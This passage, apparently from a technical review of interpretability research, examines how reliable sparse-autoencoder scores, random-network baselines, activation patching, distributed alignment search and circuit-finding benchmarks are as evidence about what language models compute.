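Later work has questioned SAE measurements for other reasons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the quality measures in SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for SAEs. Two of them failed several of his checks, and he advises against using them. The others varied more across repeated runs on the same SAE than the field had assumed, and were worse than assumed at distinguishing SAEs at different stages of training. If a measure barely distinguishes a half-trained SAE from a finished one, a small difference in scores between SAEs trained on a trained transformer and on a random one is weak evidence either that the SAEs differ or that they are alike.

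*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* measures interpretability without a written description of each latent. When a score depends on a description, a low score can mean that the latent is obscure or that the language model described it badly, as with Procter & Gamble. The new measures avoid the second problem. They are unlikely to solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because a latent that is active only on "vegetables" is easy to recognize with or without a description.

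A random baseline addresses that problem more directly, especially with entropy reported next to the score. It takes much more compute for an SAE than for a saliency map, because each random network needs a new SAE and new descriptions. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each variant of Pythia-6.9B, compared with one hour for Pythia-70M. A single random baseline therefore roughly doubles the compute a study needs. Using a hundred random networks, as the probing tests did, would take about 7,000 hours at the larger size, so for now researchers would probably have to settle for one or two.

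## Sparse autoencoders with random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained a complete SAE on a transformer with randomized weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, reports the reverse experiment, which keeps the trained transformer and fixes part of the SAE at random values. If the SAE still scores well, the score is not evidence that training found the right dictionary. The paper also reports a test on artificial data, where the researchers know the correct directions.

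An SAE with some parts fixed at random values is a weaker null model than a random transformer, because its trained parts can still learn to extract what the trained transformer's activations contain. When such an SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score may be uninformative, or the trained parts may have learned enough to justify it.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues built the artificial data from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. They trained four types of SAE on this data. TopK was the type Heap and colleagues had used. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and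 trains each to reconstruct the input on its own. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

In real language models, a few features seem to be active very often and most only rarely. When the artificial features followed such a long-tailed pattern, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them. Yet these SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, which is

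$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The two results are compatible because the SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features. If the commonest tenth of the features produces 70 percent of the variance, an SAE can explain 70 percent without learning any of the others.

TopK did much better, recovering 43 percent of the features in the long-tailed setting and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. The other three architectures recovered almost none in the equal setting (0.03 percent for Matryoshka). One version of the abstract gives 9 percent as the share of true features recovered by SAEs in general, while the abstract listed by ICML limits the claim to three of the four architectures. TopK's result shows that an SAE could solve the equal setting, so the other three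 failed there because of how they work or how the team trained them, not because the features couldn't be recovered from the data.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK succeeds only because the data is simple, since a TopK SAE with frozen parts scores about as well as a trained one on real activations. But if good and bad dictionaries can get similar scores, we can't conclude from the scores that TopK finds the wrong features in real activations.

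The artificial features were also independent of each other, which features in language models probably aren't. The team therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose 16,384 features include correlated ones and hierarchies in which one feature can be active only if another is. With 100 latents active, the average cosine between a true feature and the closest learned direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three. All four explained at least 84 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery in this setting too.

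### Three partly random SAEs

For the main experiment, the team used activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, both openly available language models. An activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, and each SAE for that model had 73,728 latents. The three baselines restrict either the SAE's encoder or its decoder.

In the *frozen decoder*, the directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. In the *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activations while the decoder learns. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

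Korznikov and colleagues compared these with fully trained SAEs on several measures. For interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents per SAE, then tested it on detection with 100 passages for each latent. The score is its accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. For sparse probing, they trained a linear probe on only the latent most associated with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language.

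The causal editing test comes from the RAVEL benchmark. The researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents.

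| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90, though the body of the paper gives the baseline score as 0.88), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which also had the best reconstruction score of the baselines (0.79 against 0.85 for the trained SAE). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder lost most of its ability to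 edit, and the soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing, where guessing gives 0.5.

The differences were also larger in other tests. With five latents instead of one, the best baseline trailed by 0.05 on probing, and Korznikov and colleagues concede that the frozen SAEs are worse at combining several latents. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline trailed by about 0.05 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for JumpReLU even with one latent.

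Causal editing scores on layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B were nearly the same for every SAE, but this is weak evidence that the frozen SAEs match the trained ones, because even the trained SAEs' edits barely worked. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended attribute and 1 for the others, which averages 0.5. The trained SAEs scored about 0.51 on layer 19 and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B. One SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B had collapsed, explaining none of the variance and performing at chance on probing, and it still scored 0.485 for editing. Only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gives a meaningful comparison of editing scores.

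### Which part each score depends on

Sparse probing uses only how strongly each latent activates, which the encoder computes. The interpretability score also depends only on when a latent is active. Both scores therefore measure the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. For example, a latent with a random direction can learn to be active on French text if adding that direction there slightly improves the reconstruction.

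The closest match in the paper was on probing with one latent, where a JumpReLU SAE with completely random decoder directions scored 0.702 and the trained SAE scored 0.704. The random SAE's encoder had still learned when each latent should be active, which would explain the match. The result is therefore good evidence that probing accuracy doesn't depend on the decoder's directions, but not that random latents detect concepts as well as learned ones.

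Causal editing does use the decoder, which has to turn the edited latents back into an activation vector. On this measure, the frozen decoder's score fell from 0.720 to 0.554, not far above the score for doing nothing. The frozen decoder in the table is also not entirely random, because the team drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, which favours directions along which activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, the variance explained fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

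The frozen encoder is the best test of whether learned activity patterns matter, because its latents respond to random projections. It did worst on probing with one latent, where it scored 0.638, well above chance. About 30 percent of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, and one responded to the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. That is plausible, and a good reason not to be impressed by a few well-chosen examples. But the concepts come from a trained language model, so these latents can reflect something the model learned even though the SAE's encoder learned nothing.

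### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

The headline results for interpretability, editing and reconstruction all rest on the soft-frozen decoder. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, training can move it as far as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Both $r$ and $u$ have length 1, and so does $d$, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The SAE can choose $u$ freely.

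This turn of 37 degrees would be modest in two dimensions, but in 2,304 dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can turn towards an initially unrelated feature and reach a cosine of about 0.6, roughly 29 times the typical value for a random direction. The adjustments that Korznikov and colleagues call "vanishingly small" are therefore large.

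They defend the baseline with a probability calculation. For a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction, the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with it is at most

$$73{,}728 \cdot e^{-2304 \cdot 0.8^2/2} \approx 10^{-315}$$

The bound is correct, but it only rules out that a feature lies within reach of a single latent. It does not rule out a cosine of 0.6, and an SAE can combine latents. Suppose $K$ latents all learn the same $u$, start from random directions at right angles to each other, and are active at equal strength. The cosine between their sum and $u$ is then

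$$\frac{0.6K}{\sqrt{0.36K^2 + 0.64K}}$$

which is 0.60 for one latent, 0.73 for two and 0.83 for four. The learned parts add up while the random parts partly cancel. An SAE with 32 latents per dimension and 160 active at a time has room for such groups, though nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs form them.

The soft-frozen result still supports the narrower claim that a dictionary can do as well as a trained one at causal editing, and nearly as well in interpretability, even if hardly any of its directions come close enough to a feature to count as recovered in the synthetic test. Showing that a latent's direction is the model's own direction for a concept requires better evidence than these scores.

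The team chose 0.8 partly because, after 10 percent of the steps in normal training, the cosines between a JumpReLU SAE's directions and their starting directions clustered near that value. After only 5 percent of the steps, the SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from slight adjustments to random directions. It can just as well mean that the soft-frozen SAE resembles a normal SAE early in training. The soft-frozen SAE ends up explaining 79 percent of the variance with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, about what the normal SAE explained after 5 percent of the steps.

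Varying the limit would help to tell these readings apart. At a cosine of 0.9, the free component is 0.44, and at 0.99 it is 0.14, about seven times the typical cosine between random directions. If the scores stayed high at 0.99, the case for randomness would be much stronger. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) found that the choice of baseline changes the answer. In tests that switch latents off, the trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by only 1.19.

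### Blaming the SAE or the score

The features in the synthetic test are known, so low recovery is evidence against the SAEs that failed. With real activations, we can't tell from equal scores alone whether the trained SAE found nothing better than the baseline did or the metric can't detect what it found.

Korznikov and colleagues moved towards the second explanation. One version of their abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", whereas the ICML version concludes that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In the body of the paper, they also say that they are not rejecting SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues had narrowed their claim about random transformers in much the same way.

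Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks helps show which differences between the baselines and the trained SAE could be noise. His repeated runs also used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but his setup was not identical, so his thresholds are only a rough guide. He estimates that a difference below 0.035 between two single runs of sparse probing with one latent may be noise, so the 0.029 difference between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE may be noise too. His threshold for automatic descriptions is 0.016, so the 0.02 or 0.03 by which the soft-frozen decoder trailed in interpretability is probably a real difference, though a small one. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 in causal editing is not evidence of a real difference, because the scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs.

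The two measures that Chanin advises against declined as the SAEs trained, so a researcher who relied on them would prefer an untrained SAE. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE variants with three seeds each and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which the synthetic tests had shown to be a poor guide to the features. On several of the remaining 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

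The most reliable measure Chanin tested was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Its noise threshold was 0.004 for one latent. Repeating the frozen comparison with this version would show whether the near-match in probing is real.

Comparisons between training runs give further evidence against treating a dictionary as the network's own list of features. Noël reports that Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data with different random seeds and found that they shared only about 30 percent of their features. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did, which counts against the architecture that did best on artificial data. Agreement of 30 percent is still far more than unrelated random directions would produce, so training does find something in the activations. But many of the latents in any one dictionary would not appear in another run.

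Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE architecture and reporting the difference on each measure, without an overall pass or fail. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so the three baselines add about 36 hours and quadruple the training time, which is practical for a model of this size. The protocol would be more informative if it also varied how far the soft-frozen directions can move.

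### Useful compared with what

Researchers can avoid relying on these metrics by testing SAEs on practical tasks, where they can check whether an SAE helps without knowing the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested SAEs on probing under difficult conditions: scarce data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that reads only a few of them should do better under these conditions because it has less to learn. The SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but not consistently.

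In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results. SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team then gave SAE research a lower priority. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues from the same year, compared methods for steering a model towards a given concept, and simple baselines again outperformed SAEs.

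These results show that SAEs are often not the best tool when someone already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it. A linear probe learns from those labels, whereas an SAE has to find its latents without them. The comparisons do not test how well SAEs find features that nobody thought to look for. SAEs have no obvious alternative for this use, but it is also the hardest one to grade.

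Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute AxBench's steering result in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If they are right, SAEs are more useful than AxBench suggested, but a good steering score would not prove that an SAE's directions are the ones the model itself uses. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one at causal editing, so the steering comparison should include it too.

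### Comparing interventions fairly

Anyone making such a comparison also has to choose how strong each intervention should be. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much this choice matters. They chose a small group of latents related to grammatical number and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the other way round, to test whether the model would switch between "is" and "are".

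They did this with two sets of latent strengths for the same dictionary, one from the SAE's own encoder and one refitted by least squares. The two sets produce changes of different sizes, so a larger effect may only reflect a larger change. One remedy is to scale both changes to the same total length. Another is to scale them until they shift the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

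On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's strengths changed which verb form was more probable in 175 cases. With equal lengths, the refitted strengths missed 11 of these changes and produced one on another input. With an equal shift in probabilities, they matched the encoder's results on every input. This second control has an advantage because it uses the outputs being evaluated, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic. They also do not treat the encoder's result as the correct one.

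Random and trained dictionaries differ from each other much more than two sets of strengths for one dictionary do, so the problem is probably worse when comparing them. The RAVEL score falls when an excessive edit changes other attributes, but it doesn't make the edits equally strong.

The measured effect of a latent also depends on where researchers intervene. They often switch a latent off at the token where it is most active and record how the model's predictions change, so the test location can differ between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random start, two of them soft-frozen, and found that in any two, only 13.9 percent of latents were most active at the same token. Among latents that were active at the same tokens in all six, differences between SAEs in how much a particular latent matters accounted for 7.6 percent of the variation when the test tokens were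 selected separately for each SAE. This share fell to about zero when Noël tested all six at the same tokens.

Noël concluded in an earlier version of the paper that a latent's causal importance is not a property of the latent, but withdrew the claim after this correction. With the tokens matched, largely the same latents mattered most in soft-frozen and freely trained SAEs, as one would expect if both had learned much the same thing. The evidence covers only 93 latents, all of which were active at common tokens in every SAE, so the overall similarity may be weaker.

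## Circuits and causal abstractions found in random networks

Probes and SAE latents don't show whether a network uses the information they pick out, so researchers also change its activations and observe what it does. To test whether the network follows a whole algorithm, they need a map between its activations and the algorithm's steps, which they usually train. A flexible enough map can make a random network appear to follow the algorithm.

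### Swapping activations between inputs

The basic technique is activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

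Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what it computes by making the same swap in the network and in a simple algorithm. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the carried digit in addition as an example. In 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, it carries a 0. If the carry from the second sum replaces the one in the first, the algorithm returns 32. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold the carry. If the network also answers 32, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs.

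Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If 170 out of 200 swaps give the predicted answer, the IIA is 85 percent.

The carry may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method for finding it, trains an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. If $h_b$ is the activation for the base input (17 + 25) and $h_s$ the activation for the source (30 + 47), the network continues from

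$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\text{ with some entries taken from }\phi(h_s)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. In ordinary DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in activation space. But like a probe, $\phi$ is trained on the right answers, so a high IIA could come from $\phi$ rather than the network.

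### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Inputs can be arbitrary real numbers |
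| Injective layers | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | A ReLU or a narrow layer merges inputs |
| Strictly surjective outputs | From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer, without a tie | A language model can't produce certain tokens |
| Matching order | Each step of the algorithm can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer left over | The network is too small |
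| Task solved | The network gives the right answer to every input | The network makes mistakes |

An alignment is perfect here if the network and the algorithm agree after every swap of values that actual runs can produce, including runs with earlier swaps.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. Since the inputs are countable, $\phi$ can give each one its own code and write the full code into every coordinate. In a layer with two units, for example, $\phi$ could turn the activation for 17 + 25 into (1725, 1725) and the one for 30 + 47 into (3047, 3047). Either coordinate alone identifies the two numbers being added, so a lookup table can map it to the carry or any other variable in any algorithm.

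Swapping the first coordinate gives (3047, 1725), a pair that no sum produces without a swap. The map can therefore send it back to any unused activation, including one from which the network outputs 32. If another algorithm predicted 42 for the same swap, $\phi$ could send the pair to an activation that leads to 42. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so the map can use each one at most once and stay invertible. Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer. The correct answers after swaps come from the map, and the network only has to be able to output them.

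Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}(\phi(h)) = h$, so the map has no effect and can't correct a network that gets the original question wrong. This is why the theorem needs the fifth assumption. A random network violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the construction suggests that random networks might still score well, because IIA mostly concerns swapped activations, and the map can send those almost anywhere. Random networks may also satisfy the second assumption, because Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct at initialization if they compute with unlimited precision.

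### Perfect scores without training

The experiments with random networks support this. In one task, a network received four vectors of four numbers each and had to determine whether $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ were both true or both false. The obvious algorithm computes the two equalities and compares them. On a trained three-layer MLP, rotations matched this algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. When Sutter and colleagues used a ten-layer invertible network as the map instead, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. From the rotation results alone, a researcher could have concluded that the third layer no longer represented the two equalities separately.

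In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the best of five runs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Simpler maps reached similar IIA only gradually as the network trained.

Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer directly from it, stayed at about 50 percent with every map. The activations seemed to contain the vector's identity, so the team attributed the failure to their map's limited capacity. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and gradient descent may not find it.

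The other main task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm stores which name is repeated and answers with the other. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters by swapping activations in the middle layer. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the random versions of all four matched the algorithm perfectly. The trained versions of the two smaller models matched it less well than the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of small models crowd into a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the names.

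The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. If a researcher compared the trained model with random ones, as in the test proposed for probes, the models would all tie and the p-value would be about 1.

IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not how the model finds an indirect object. The maps in the main experiments did work on unseen test examples, so this result doesn't mean that all high scores come from memorization. Still, testing on held-out names is an easy check that researchers can add to any such study.

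### What a linear map assumes

A rotation doesn't have this freedom. If $P$ projects onto the directions being swapped, the new activation is always

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

Once the directions are learned, this formula determines the result for every pair of inputs, so the map can't store a separate answer for each swap. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. A high score with a rotation is therefore stronger evidence about the network.

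But it does so only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, which it may not. Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, and other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. The circle is a weaker counterexample, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can swap both of the plane's dimensions at once. But some variables an algorithm needs may not fit into a few directions. Researchers therefore risk missing something the network does if they allow only rotations, and finding something it doesn't do if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

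Even a rotation may partly learn the task. Earlier studies had sometimes found above-chance scores when applying causal abstraction methods to random models, and in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Researchers who use probes had debated the same trade-off between simple probes and accurate ones without resolving it. Arora and colleagues have since adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they can't formally justify the preference. They recommend deciding case by case, which relies heavily on the judgement of researchers with a stake in the result.

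### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score can mean little even in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every circuit in them. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

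They searched in two directions. In the first, they started from the network, ran each possible circuit with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Both readings fit the activations. Such choices multiply across a whole circuit, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

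They started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

| | Hidden layers of 2 units | Hidden layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of explanations, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

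The larger networks had many more explanations. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect alignment. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not change significantly beyond four gates.

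The counts exaggerate the disagreement, though. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different places, so two circuits that differ by a single superfluous connection count separately. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, which allows many different interpretations. The more serious result is that two different algorithms reached perfect IIA in the same network, because someone who had tested only one would have reported it as the network's algorithm.

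It is hard to say how far this extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but those layers had only three units each. Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't establish which one the network relies on, since several can be equally sparse, and the network may rely on a circuit with one more unit. Comparing with random networks wouldn't establish it either, because all of these explanations come from a network that learned the task.

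Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough, but that isn't enough to establish which algorithm the network runs.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Patching can also succeed by creating a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

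$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal goes through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value $h_2$ is connected but dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The rule is

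$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\, v$$

and the result is (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the patch on $h_3$ gave. The disconnected part of the direction detects the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers this difference to the dormant part, which changes the output. No input to this network ever produces a hidden state with a 2 in the middle.

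Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to search that MLP for a direction that holds the position. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

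| Patched activations | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected from the output. This gives DAS many disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. The residual stream direction depended much less on its disconnected part, and patching it without that part still removed 127.5 percent of the preference.

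### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good explanation may involve a disconnected part.

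They demonstrate this with the copying network. Its faithful direction is $h_3$, or (0, 0, 1). The component of this direction along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this component alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction would therefore count as an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

This argument depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because this network's output weights read only one direction and the connected parts of both candidates lie along it. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2 the output weights can read up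 to 768 directions, so the test can separate candidates there.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. The patch in the MLP changed at most 4.2 percent of the answers, whereas GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. In their own work on another model, they had seen an IIA of around 85 percent, and they consider 4.2 percent a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component is important if patching it removes half of the preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

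The two sides disagree mostly about what a successful patch should establish. A direction that changes the model's predictions is useful to someone who wants to control the model, however the direction works. But patching the whole layer gives strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 stores the name's position in the layer 8 MLP, and DAS alone would not have revealed that evidence. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-authored the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

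### Testing circuits against alternatives

Some researchers have developed stricter tests for such explanations. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, automatically checks a hypothesis by replacing activations with values from other inputs. For example, if an explanation of the indirect object task gives no role to where the story happens, swapping activations that carry only the location between a sentence about a bar and one about a shop should not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, that counts against the explanation, but passing the test does not rule out other explanations that make the same prediction. Shi and colleagues (2024) used hypothesis tests to examine whether circuits are a sensible way to describe networks at all.

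MIB compares methods for finding circuits with a random baseline, but it randomizes the circuit and leaves the trained model alone. Let $m$ be the model's preference between two answers, measured for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$ and a network with every component switched off, $\varnothing$. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the three preferences are 3, 4 and −1, $f$ is 0.8. Mueller and colleagues average the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so the best score is 0. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method for each model and task scored between 0.00 and 0.18. The best methods therefore find connections that matter more than randomly chosen ones. One method, which only compares the vectors that components write and read and never intervenes on the network, did worse than random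 circuits in three of 11 cases.

The benchmark also includes a model in which the researchers planted a known circuit, so they could check how well each method ranked the connections. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random rankings. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, although it had produced the most faithful circuits for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. Whatever the cause, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may not recover the correct circuit in another.

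MIB uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did no better than the network's ordinary units. The results only partly supported the carrying algorithm for addition, with DAS reaching 65 percent IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1 and 35 percent in Gemma-2.

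MIB's private test set for the indirect object task contains new names, which should reveal whether a map has memorized the old ones. The benchmark also drops inputs that the model gets wrong. This excludes random networks, which would have few inputs left, but it also restores the fifth assumption of Sutter's theorem. If the other four assumptions hold, an unrestricted map could still fit any algorithm on the remaining inputs. MIB accepts non-linear maps, so its protection against them depends largely on how much the hidden test examples differ from the public ones.

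### Looking inside an average

IIA is an average, so an intermediate value could mean that an explanation works moderately well everywhere or that it works perfectly on some inputs and not on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They draw a graph in which each input is a point and connect two inputs if swapping activations between them, in either direction, gives the predicted answers. They then look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected.

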